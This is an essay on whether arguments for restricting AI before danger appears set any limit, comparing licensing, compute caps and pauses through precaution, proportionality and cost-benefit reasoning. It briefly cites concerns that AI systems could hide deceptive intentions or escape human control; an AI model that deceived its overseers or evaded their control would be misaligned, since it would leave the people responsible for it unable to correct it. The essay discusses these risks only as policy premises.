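# Whether arguments from unobservable AI risk set any limit on the restrictions they justify

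## The case for restricting AI before the danger appears, and the demand for a limit

Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) because of harms that no AI system has yet caused. Some researchers and campaigners expect that future systems could escape human control or give a few people the means to kill a great many. They want restrictions in place before anyone builds such systems, because they think that by the time the danger is obvious, nobody will be able to stop it. Critics often grant that the danger is possible but object to the reasoning, because a government that accepted it could use it to justify any restriction, from a licence requirement to worldwide monitoring of computers. So they ask for a *limiting principle*, which is a rule, drawn from the argument itself, for determining which further measures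 the argument does not justify.

Much of the dispute is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though laws and proposals define the word differently.

### The lead-time argument

The case for acting early depends on how long things take, so it can be called the "lead-time argument". It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some harms from advanced AI would be irreversible, human extinction being the worst of them.
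2. Warning may not come. The risk is unobservable, in the sense that its signs may be absent or hidden until the harm occurs.
3. Safeguards such as laws, regulators, treaties and technical controls take years to build.
4. Therefore governments must prepare or impose restrictions before they have evidence of the danger.

An exchange in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), hosted by Liron Shapira, shows why the first premise matters. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, held that developers should be free to release new technology as long as they avoid recklessness and gross negligence, since the courts can make them pay for the damage. Tegmark, a professor at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded the point and added that if a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100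 trillion of damage, lawsuits would bankrupt the company and still leave the victims mostly uncompensated. He agreed that such extreme risks are a classic case for public policy that goes beyond liability after the fact.

The second premise has a weaker and a stronger version, which need different support. The weaker version is that people miss signs that are available. Winter and Bullock give two examples in *Radical Optionality* of people reacting late even though the data existed. Epidemiologists in early 2020 dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and the International Energy Agency spent more than a decade predicting that solar power would level off while the industry kept growing at about 25% a year. The stronger version is that there may be no signs to see. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives better support for this version in *Reasoning through arguments against taking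 AI safety seriously*. He points out that engineers design how an AI system learns rather than designing its behaviour directly, and that what it learns is so opaque that they struggle to rule out hidden intentions or deception.

Bengio also states the third premise in its usual form, that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, whereas legislation, regulatory bodies and treaties take "many years, if not decades". He adds a premise that shorter versions of the argument tend to leave out, that the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. Without a figure like this, the argument would apply equally to any imaginable catastrophe.

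Not everyone accepts the step to the conclusion. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball described democratic government as "sort of meant to be reactive", in that the people have an impulse and the government responds to it. This is in tension with his concession to Tegmark, though the two are compatible if early action is the exception and must be justified each time. The conclusion is also imprecise. "Prepare or impose" covers both training inspectors and shutting a laboratory, and slow institutions are a much better reason for the first than for the second.

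### The measures in dispute

A little technical vocabulary is necessary here. A modern AI model consists largely of an enormous set of numbers, its weights or parameters. *Training* is the process of setting them: computers run the model on huge quantities of data, measure its errors, adjust the weights slightly to reduce those errors, and repeat. Engineers express the total work in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 AI chips, which are processors built to do many such operations at once, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and that each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The training run then uses

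10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Computing power ("compute") is attractive to regulate because training at this scale needs many expensive chips, which very few firms make. Using a finished model costs far less. A developer can keep the model's weights private and give users access through its own service, or publish them, creating an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and modify. Bengio notes that nobody can repair such a model after release when someone finds a vulnerability in it.

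The mildest proposed measure is disclosure, in which developers tell a regulator or the public what they are building and what their safety tests found. People on both sides support some disclosure. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" and oppose most special controls on it, list transparency and auditing as common ground in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

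Licensing goes further, because it requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Tegmark proposes an "FDA for AI", named after the US agency that approves medicines, under which companies would have to satisfy independent experts that their system's harms are acceptably small. A compute cap would forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP, without case-by-case judgement. A ban on open weights would let companies train and sell models but not publish the weights.

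A pause stops the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called on laboratories to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Hardware monitoring would let inspectors, or the chips themselves, report what large computers are doing. In one design that Bengio describes, high-end chips would run only code that a mutually chosen authority had approved. The most restrictive proposals are bans on research, which would forbid people to develop superintelligence or to work on methods that lead to it. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a related restriction, on the movement of AI researchers between countries.

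This order is rough. A six-month pause is less burdensome than a low permanent cap, and hardware monitoring may involve extensive surveillance without prohibiting anything.

### What the premises leave open

Irreversible harm, late warning and slow institutions are reasons to act early, but they don't favor or rule out any particular measure, whether a reporting rule or a ban on research. Proponents sometimes write as if there were only one alternative to carrying on. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj objects to the common framing of "two choices", in which we either accept the current pace and its risk or slow down at trivial cost, because the cost depends on how the slowdown is achieved. For example, whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would hold great power, and that power could itself cause an irreversible disaster.

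A proponent can fairly answer that most arguments for safety have this gap. Fires kill, they start without notice and a fire brigade takes years to train, yet nobody concludes that the state may ban kitchens. The critics' charge is strongest as a reply to this answer, because the possible loss from a fire limits what prevention is worth, while extinction sets no obvious limit. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI* (Conn, 2017) discusses a principle, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, under which risks call for mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". If the expected impact is vast, the mitigation must be vast too. A run of quiet years is also evidence that present fire precautions suffice. Under the second premise, quiet years provide no such evidence about AI, because people would observe them whether or not the danger was growing. And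 when people find ways around a restriction, the premises that supported it also support a stricter one.

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want proponents to say "where they would draw the line", such as whether they would restrict open-weight models or require approval for each new release. If proponents cannot specify a limit, the two argue, we should expect their demands to escalate as AI advances. Adam Thierer, who favors free innovation, makes a related argument in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a global regulator or a mass surveillance scheme could create existential risks larger than those it was meant to remove.

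The charge can be overstated, because a reason for a measure doesn't settle whether a government should adopt it. This distinction is central to an exchange in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on mass surveillance. The essay's author accepts that Bostrom offers the danger as one consideration in favour of surveillance, to be weighed against others, but still reads the proposal as an illustration of what the huge expected values attached to existential risk might justify. The lead-time argument likewise gives only a reason for restriction. The main question is whether any reason against restriction could ever outweigh it.

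### Broccoli and the origin of the demand

The phrase "limiting principle" comes from legal argument and was used most famously in a case about health insurance. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required most Americans to buy insurance or pay a penalty. The US Constitution gives Congress only certain listed powers, including the power to regulate commerce between the states. The government argued that this power covered the insurance requirement because nearly everyone eventually needs health care, and people without insurance shift their costs to others.

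At the hearing in the Supreme Court's *Department of Health and Human Services v. Florida* (2012), Justice Antonin Scalia said that everybody has to buy food sooner or later, "therefore, you can make people buy broccoli". Donald Verrilli, for the government, answered that food was different because people can predict when they will need it and shops do not give it to those who cannot pay. Scalia replied that one could also distinguish the case by noting that the person had blue eyes, and he wanted to know whether the difference was a *principled* one. Any measure differs from the next in some respect, but a difference limits an argument only if it is connected to the argument's reason for acting.

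Chief Justice John Roberts worried that once the Court accepted that everybody was in the health care market, "all bets are off", and Justice Samuel Alito asked Verrilli to state his limiting principle as succinctly as he could. Verrilli answered that Congress could impose such a duty where a wider regulatory scheme would otherwise undermine itself. He added that it could regulate how people pay for a service they are virtually certain to need, at a time and cost they cannot foresee, when they may shift that cost to others.

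This did not persuade Roberts, who wrote in that June's ruling (Supreme Court, 2012) that the government's logic would justify a compulsory purchase "to solve almost any problem", and that Congress could deal with bad diets by ordering everyone to buy vegetables. The requirement survived because Roberts upheld it under the power to tax, as Teaching American History's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* sets out. Roberts also rejected the idea that Congress may direct a person's conduct today because of "prophesied future activity". That objection applies poorly to AI, because Roberts allowed that Congress can anticipate the effects of an activity already under way, and training AI models is such an activity.

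Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the broccoli argument specious. "When contemplated in its extreme, almost any power looks dangerous," she wrote, in a passage reprinted in Hudson Kingston's *A head of broccoli a day keeps the individual mandate away* (2012). She also borrowed Robert Bork's remark that lawyers live on the slippery slope of analogies but are "not supposed to ski it to the bottom". According to Fortune's *The constitutional right to a free lunch* (2012), she pointed to the chain of inferences a court would have to accept before concluding that a vegetable mandate would lower health costs. A similar test might help with AI. The more doubtful steps there are between a restriction and the harm it is supposed to prevent, the weaker the case for it would be.

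A more general reply to the demand is that a limit can be worked out later. *Why Broccoli?* (Rosen and Schmidt 2013) shows that the Supreme Court usually declines to state a limiting principle until it has heard several cases from which it can derive one. On this view, it is unreasonable to require proponents of the first AI restriction to map every later one. That would be a fair answer if regulators could count on learning as they went. They can learn what a licensing scheme costs, but if the second premise is true, they mostly cannot learn whether it has prevented a catastrophe. Proponents who rely on that premise therefore have a weaker case for postponing the limit.

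### Three tests

A limiting principle for AI restrictions should do three things.

- **It rules out some measure.** The measure should be one that somebody might really propose. A principle that excludes only absurdities leaves the dispute where it was.
- **People who disagree about the risk can apply it.** Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and someone who puts it at one in a million should be able to agree on whether a given measure is within the limit.
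- **It stays put as technology changes.** A number in the rule may move, provided that the rule fixes in advance what moves it and how far.

"Commensurate with expected impact" fails the second test because the two people above have estimates of that impact that differ by a factor of 50,000. A compute cap does much better on that test, since anyone can compare a training run with a number, and everything below the number is unrestricted. The cap is weaker on the third test. In *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes an international cap, the supervising agency may lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proves safe, so the range of permitted work depends on later decisions. Tegmark's licensing standard would apply to any system that plausible experts think could cause harm, so its boundary depends on who counts as plausible.

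### Two charges that need different answers

Critics tend to conflate two complaints. The logical one is that the lead-time argument sets no limit on the restrictions it justifies, which is true of its premises as they stand. Proponents can answer it by adding a premise, such as that a restriction's downsides must be smaller than the harm it prevents, or that the restriction must not itself create an irreversible danger. The added premise then has to pass the three tests.

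Some critics argue that even a stated limit may not hold in practice. In *AI doomers will doom us*, Vivek Haldar predicts that inspectors will begin with data centres and the specialised chips inside them. Because a developer could train a dangerous system on ordinary processors, they will then monitor all computing. They will monitor factories to prevent secret chip production, and electricity use to find secret factories. Finally, the same body will turn to other technologies. The scenario is persuasive because each step closes a real loophole left by the one before, but Haldar does not show that a government would think every loophole worth closing. Ball, in the debate with Tegmark, doubted for political reasons that a regulator with authority over such a general technology would keep to extinction risks. He argued that industries threatened by AI would press the regulator to guard against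 job losses too.

Settling the practical charge requires evidence about what happens to restrictions once they exist, not better logic. The history in Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay is mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet; the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Court rulings and executive action rolled back the US government's controls on encryption software. But the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite helped create an expanding surveillance apparatus, which the public accepted. In all of these cases, people could at least compare the restriction with crimes that had happened. They cannot do this when a restriction is aimed at an unobservable risk, and such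 a restriction could remain after it is no longer needed without anyone being able to prove that it should go.

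## Precaution and proportionality as limits

Environmental regulators faced the lead-time argument long before anyone applied it to AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a standard case, asbestos, where it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time researchers had established the link to lung disease. Experiences like this gave rise to the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious harm before scientists have established it. Critics objected that such rules could justify anything, and defenders answered with *proportionality*, which in its usual legal form requires that a measure suit its aim, restrict no more than necessary and impose no excessive burden. If proportionality limits restrictions on chemicals and fisheries, AI safety advocates could add it to their own argument as the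 missing premise.

### A template with three slots

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, build on an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three slots in every version of the principle. They hold the harm, the evidence linking the activity to the harm, and the remedy, which can be anything from research on alternatives to stopping the activity. The template is:

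*If an activity threatens harm H, and the evidence for this is at least E, then apply remedy R.*

How much a precautionary principle requires depends on how its terms are specified. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992, contains a mild version. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone could comply while taking no precautions at all, as long as they never gave scientific uncertainty as their reason.

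At the other extreme is a rule in which the harm is catastrophe and the only evidence required is that nobody can rule it out. Manson calls this the catastrophe principle. With "stop" as the remedy, it becomes the unlimited rule that critics of AI restrictions fear. It would justify banning university courses in machine learning as readily as a large training run, since nobody can rule out that some graduate will build a system that causes a catastrophe.

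Manson's objection to this kind of precautionary argument resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is eternal. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe in him to avoid punishment. Manson objects that, for all anyone knows, the precaution will also cause a catastrophe.

Turner and Hartzell note that fixing the precautionary rule by setting a demanding standard of evidence would make it useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. This problem is acute when the harm may come without warning signs, because the evidence then has to be indirect, such as an argument from how engineers train AI systems.

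The template has another defect as a source of limits, which is clearest in a general form that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Alan Randall's work on risk. Under that form, when the evidence and the threat both exceed set levels, we should invoke "a remedy more potent than R". This sets a minimum strength for the remedy but no maximum. Rules of this kind specify when to act, so any limit on the action has to come from somewhere else.

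### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions of the principle justify no course of action, whereas critics of AI restrictions worry that precaution justifies any restriction. Strong versions require regulation of any activity that might be harmful, even when nobody can show that harm is likely. Since regulation might be harmful too, the principle ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between". For example, it would forbid a government from halting AI research to prevent a possible catastrophe, because the halt might delay a vaccine.

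These two complaints are compatible, because people rarely apply the principle to every risk at once. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because we consider some risks and ignore others. We feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and overlook the wider effects of regulation. So a rule that would forbid everything if applied consistently can support almost any restriction when the person applying it considers only one danger.

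Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a weak version of the principle. Randall argues that the paralysis depends on assuming that any risk, however small, triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions mention only severe harms, and case studies of late regulation suggest that inaction has often been the worse mistake. This reply works well for asbestos but less well for AI, because the two sides disagree about whether the dangers of restriction are comparable to the dangers of going ahead.

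Sunstein does not oppose spending money on unlikely disasters, and the 2003 article gives counterterrorism as a reasonable example. His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) defends a narrower rule, an "anti-catastrophe principle", for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. It lets regulators concentrate on the worst outcomes but requires them to consider what the precautions cost and whether the precautions carry catastrophic risks themselves. The principle does not apply to most ordinary regulation, but it does apply to AI because extinction is clearly a catastrophe. Any limit on AI restrictions would therefore have to come from the requirement to count the costs.

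### When to reason from the worst case

The formal version of concentrating on the worst outcomes is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is hard to defend as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first option yields 7 in the better scenario and 6 in the worse one, while the second yields 15 and 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first option because 6 is more than 5. But if the better scenario has a 99% chance, the first option yields an average of only 6.99, and the second yields 14.9.

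The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

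Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and the survey evidence that Bengio cites helps to show that the threat is realistic. Although the survey supplies a number, it need not violate the condition about likelihoods, because an average of expert hunches is a very insecure estimate and Bengio would not let it drive policy alone. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a way to depend less on this condition by arguing that the precautionary principle rests better on risk-avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, than on a dislike of unknown probabilities.

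The condition about gains is much harder to satisfy. Bengio considers the possibility that AI could quickly double life expectancy, and someone with a terminal illness would care a lot about that. It is also unclear whether restricting AI would guarantee any minimum. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, takes Gardiner's rule to cover cases where the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing. He objects that nearly every decision rule recommends precaution in those cases, so they don't help us with hard ones.

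An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how much difference a guarantee makes. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The treatment would harm animals that drink the water (a loss of 5), but the death of the lake would be worse (a loss of 12).

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
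| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for the treatment. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, compares how far each choice could fall short of the best one in hindsight. The largest shortfall is 5 for adding the iron acetate and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule recommends the treatment. People have proposed both rules as interpretations of the precautionary principle.

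A global halt to AI development has the same structure as the treatment. It might prevent a catastrophe, it might be unnecessary, or it might fail because somebody builds the system in secret. The last case is the worst result in the table, because humanity bears the burdens of the halt and suffers the catastrophe anyway. If the catastrophe is extinction, the added burdens arguably hardly matter and the worst cases are tied, but maximin still gives no reason to prefer the halt. Anyone defending a halt by worst-case reasoning has to show that it would almost certainly work, or switch to a rule that gives weight to more than the worst case.

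### Steel's version of proportionality

Defenders of precaution often reply to Sunstein that a ban is only one possible remedy and that a proportionate response may be milder. Steel thinks this reply is promising but incomplete, because a mild remedy can also cause harm serious enough to trigger the precautionary principle. He divides proportionality into two requirements.

*Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that, among the precautions that pass this test, we should prefer the less costly. Steel's example is the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a pre-emptive war in those circumstances, precaution could not justify the invasion.

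Consistency requires considering every plausible effect of the precaution. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested that a precaution is relative to a context. On this view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel replies that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and significant harm of the action being decided on. By the same reasoning, someone who proposes international control of AI chips must also consider, as part of that proposal, how the control could be abused.

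To apply the test, Steel first chooses a safety target and counts failure to meet it as the harm. He then selects the least demanding standard of evidence at which the principle does not condemn its own remedy. We can write this as a comparison. Let *a* be the strength of the evidence that unrestricted AI development leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and *r* the strength of the evidence that the restriction leads to one. A rule with evidence standard *k* supports the restriction if *a* ≥ *k*, and avoids condemning it if *r* < *k*. Some value of *k* does both only when

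*r* < *a*.

So the test can be applied by ranking two bodies of evidence without estimating exact probabilities, which is useful when the probabilities are so uncertain. It also sets a limit, because it rules out any restriction that is at least as credible a route to irreversible disaster as the technology it restricts.

But the consistency and efficiency tests set no ceiling on cost. A restriction that made everyone poorer for decades without risking a catastrophe would pass the consistency test, because that kind of poverty doesn't count as the specified harm. The efficiency test would favour any cheaper restriction that met the safety target, but if there were none, it would not reject the expensive one, because it only ranks the options that remain. A ceiling has to come from a separate judgement about what the protection is worth, which numerical cost-benefit models are meant to supply.

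### The European Commission's conditions

The most influential official attempt to discipline the principle is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which presents the problem as one of balancing the freedom and rights of individuals and industry against the need to reduce risk. When regulators decide to act, their measures should meet five conditions:

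- **Proportionality:** the measures fit the chosen level of protection.
- **Non-discrimination:** regulators do not apply them in a discriminatory way.
- **Consistency:** they resemble measures already taken in similar situations. (Steel uses the same word for something else.)
- **Costs and benefits:** regulators examine what both action and inaction would bring.
- **Review:** regulators revisit the measures as scientific evidence develops.

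The Commission presented these conditions partly as a guard against disguised protectionism, and some of them are better suited to that purpose than to limiting restrictions on AI. Non-discrimination would count against a safety rule that burdened only foreign laboratories, but not against a worldwide ban that applied equally to everyone, however harsh it was. Consistency with earlier measures is more useful, because it would require a government to explain why AI needs harsher treatment than, say, research on dangerous viruses.

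The weak point is the phrase "chosen level of protection". Somebody has to choose the level, and proportionality constrains only the measures used to reach it. If a government decides to tolerate no more than a negligible chance of human extinction, very severe measures may be proportionate to that decision. Examining costs and benefits could lead the government to revise that level, but the conditions don't specify how much cost is too much.

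Review also works less well when the risk is unobservable. According to the European Commission, measures should stay in place while the data remain "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and society considers the risk too high to impose. Data on a harm without warning signs could remain inconclusive forever. Because both conditions must hold, a government could still end the restriction by deciding to accept the risk, but that would be a political decision, as imposing the restriction was.

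The communication also lets regulators make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence, which could partly remedy this. If AI developers had to show how their systems behave before selling them, they would have a reason to find out.

### A licence and a long halt

Two measures from opposite ends of the debate serve as examples. Under the licensing scheme, a national regulator must approve the training of the largest models. Under the halt, all major governments forbid the training of more capable models for thirty years and inspect computing facilities to enforce the ban. The harm is assumed to be an irreversible catastrophe, either extinction or a permanent tyranny.

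If mere possibility is enough evidence, both measures fail the consistency test. A licensing regime could conceivably hold back careful companies while a reckless foreign rival builds the fatal system. The test therefore needs a higher standard, perhaps a credible account of how the catastrophe would happen, with some evidence for the main steps. Bengio's case that AI might escape human control arguably meets this standard. The case that licensing would cause a catastrophe looks weaker, since a government can amend or repeal a licensing law when it goes wrong. Licensing therefore passes, unless the worry about foreign rivals is much better founded than it seems.

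The halt is harder to judge. One state might cheat and gain a monopoly on advanced AI, the inspectors might acquire so much power that nobody could remove them, or enforcement might start a war. Thierer adds that sweeping controls could deprive humanity of technologies that reduce other existential risks. If any of these accounts is at least as credible as the account of AI escaping control, the halt fails the test. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million will probably think it fails, while someone who puts it at 5% may well not. The test doesn't settle their disagreement, but it shows what they need to investigate, such as how often states cheat on arms agreements and whether inspectorates accumulate power.

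A proponent could also defend the halt by redefining the harm. If only extinction counts, a permanent tyranny is no longer an objection under the consistency test, and the halt looks much better. This is a reason to fix the definition before comparing measures, and to be suspicious of definitions that exclude the main danger of the proposer's own remedy.

Suppose that both measures pass. The *least restrictive means* test, the "no more than necessary" part of proportionality, rules out a measure if a milder one would achieve the same aim. If the aim is to reduce the risk substantially, licensing might be enough, which would make the halt disproportionate. If the aim is to make the probability of extinction "infinitesimal", as Bengio puts it, licensing probably isn't enough. The halt might then be the mildest measure that works, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) can describe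 its proposed worldwide treaty as proportionate on similar grounds.

Even with an agreed aim, the choice between licensing and a general halt depends on whether examiners could tell a safe system from a dangerous one. If they could, licensing would stop only the dangerous systems, and a general halt would be needlessly harsh. If they couldn't, a conscientious regulator would have to refuse every application, and licensing would become a halt with no end date. In 2024, Bengio held that nobody knew how to make a superintelligent system behave as its developers intended. On that view, licensing and a halt differ less than they seem to, at least for the most advanced systems.

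### Bengio's appeal to precaution and Thierer's case against it

Bengio explicitly applies the precautionary principle to AI. Given the stakes, he wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. If humanity could coordinate perfectly, he writes, it could avoid all experiments with a "non-trivial risk" of producing an uncontrolled AI as capable as humans. This fills all three slots, and it limits the restriction, because experiments with only a trivial risk could continue. But he gives no figure for "non-trivial", and people who disagree about the risk would put the boundary in very different places. Since coordination is imperfect, he recommends combining safety research, regulation and treaties.

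Thierer would make the freedom to innovate the default. He takes the precautionary principle to mean that a technology stays off the market until a regulator approves it, and he objects to proposals that would make AI unlawful by default. He argues that such rules lead to lost products, higher prices, slower growth and fewer jobs, and that these losses are easy to miss because nobody sees the products that never appeared. He also argues that developers learn to improve technology through trial and error, and that regulation cut this learning short for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. This is a serious objection to licensing but a much weaker one to milder remedies that also fit the template, such as disclosure or publicly funded safety research.

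Bengio responds to the argument from lost benefits by saying that most of them would only be delayed. We might "find the cure for cancer a bit later", whereas extinction would be permanent. This is persuasive for a delay of a few years, but much less so for a thirty-year halt, during which a great many people would die of cancer.

Bengio points out that lawmakers normally patch a law each time a company finds a loophole, but may not get many attempts against a superintelligent system. Thierer's argument for learning by trial and error assumes that early mistakes are survivable, which was true of the technologies he mentions. It is probably true of most AI systems too, so his argument keeps much of its force against rules that cover ordinary AI products.

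Thierer's other main objection is that bans and pauses are futile because many countries would never agree to them. Bengio concedes that treaties are difficult, particularly because software is easy to hide, but he thinks they would be worthwhile even if they only reduced the probability of catastrophe. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect treaty, unless the treaty makes things worse by restraining only the countries that comply.

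Thierer accepts precaution for specific uses of AI that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. His concession suggests restricting particular uses and leaving the underlying technology alone, a limit that is fairly easy to apply. Bengio could not accept it as a general limit, because the system he fears might be dangerous before anyone had chosen a use for it.

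## Weighing the expected benefit of each restriction against its cost

Cost-benefit analysis can set the limit on cost that Steel's tests lack. The analyst puts a value on avoiding the catastrophe, estimates how much each restriction lowers its probability, and compares that expected benefit with the restriction's cost. Stricter restrictions usually cost more, and each successive one has less risk left to remove, so at some point the next should no longer be worth its cost.

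### The marginal rule

The comparison has to be made one measure at a time. Let Δ*p* be the further cut in the probability of catastrophe that a measure brings, on top of the measures already in place. Let *L* be the loss from the catastrophe, *C* the cost of the measure (including any benefits of AI that it delays), and Δ*q* the probability that the measure itself causes a disaster, which for now we can assume is equally bad. A government should add the measure only if

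Δ*p* × *L* > *C* + Δ*q* × *L*.

Suppose a country has 100 million people and its government values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. Extinction would cost the country $1,000 trillion, counting only its present inhabitants, so cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 trillion. Suppose also that the risk starts at 1% and the government considers four measures in order of severity. The numbers are invented.

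| Measure | Further cut in risk (points) | Value of the cut | Cost | New risk created (points) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.30 | $3.0tn | $0.05tn | 0 | +$2.95tn |
| Licensing | 0.15 | $1.5tn | $0.4tn | 0.01 ($0.1tn) | +$1.0tn |
| Compute cap | 0.08 | $0.8tn | $0.5tn | 0.02 ($0.2tn) | +$0.1tn |
| Thirty-year halt | 0.05 | $0.5tn | $3.0tn | 0.03 ($0.3tn) | −$2.8tn |

The government should adopt only the first three measures. If it looked only at the whole package, it would also adopt the halt, because the four measures together still show a net benefit of $1.25 trillion, and the net benefit of disclosure hides the net loss from the halt. A proponent who defends a long list of restrictions by comparing their total cost with the cost of extinction makes this mistake.

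The one legitimate reason to assess measures together is that some work only in combination. For example, a treaty limiting training runs may achieve little without inspectors, who would have nothing to do without the treaty. The government should then treat the two as one measure, but it still has to ask whether that measure is worth adding to its other measures.

### What happens when the loss is nearly infinite

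The rule stopped at the compute cap because *L* was large but limited. Many people who worry about extinction think the loss is far greater, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) suggests that if humanity lasted another million years, there might be 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

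To see what this does to the rule, we can rewrite it as

(Δ*p* − Δ*q*) × *L* > *C*.

As *L* grows, the cost matters less, until any measure passes if it removes more risk than it creates. Multiplying the loss in the example by 1,000 changes the thirty-year halt from a net cost of $2.8 trillion to a net benefit of $197 trillion. With Huemer's 100 trillion lives, each valued at $10 million, a government should be willing to pay $1 trillion for a measure that cuts the risk by one in a billion. Nobody could detect a change that small, so it would be impossible to show that the next measure was not worth adopting.

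Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, because a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs anything that is certain but ordinary. In *Pascal's mugging*, a well-known example, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a vast number of lives in return. You are almost sure he is lying, but whatever probability you give his story, he can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

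Proponents of AI restrictions often reply that their case differs from Pascal's mugging because they put the risk at several per cent. This is a good reply for the first few measures. But the rule depends on how much risk the *next* measure removes, and after a government has adopted the most effective measures, the next one may remove very little. Someone who starts from a 5% risk can therefore still end up justifying a restriction by a tiny chance that it prevents a catastrophe, which is the same reasoning as in Pascal's mugging.

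If the loss is infinite, the rule fails. Halving the probability of an infinite loss leaves the expected loss infinite, so no measure reduces it. We could restore a limit on restrictions by counting only people who are alive now, ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or capping how bad any outcome can be. Each option is defensible, but each is a moral choice that cannot be derived from the danger of AI.

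### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) places a very high value on reducing the risk, even though his baseline calculation counts only people alive today. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

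In his model, a representative person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of several years, humanity goes extinct with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If it survives, the person enjoys future lifetime utility *V*, discounted by a factor β. The best level of spending satisfies

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the reduction in extinction probability from spending that dollar, multiplied by the value of surviving. This is the marginal rule for a continuous amount of spending, without the term for new risks.

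Jones's baseline assumptions are:

- The extinction risk is 1% without any mitigation, and it materialises once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The rest of an average person's life is worth about 180 years of consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also runs 10 million simulations in which the risk varies between 0 and 2% and the other main inputs vary too. The average optimal share is 8.1% of GDP, but the optimum is zero in 33.1% of the simulations, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

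The zeros show that the model limits what a small risk can justify. With the other inputs at their baseline values, spending nothing is best when the risk is 0.1%, and spending becomes worthwhile at about 0.3% by Jones's approximate formula. Under this model, the person from earlier who puts the risk at one in a million would therefore spend nothing, and the person who puts it at 5% would spend a great deal.

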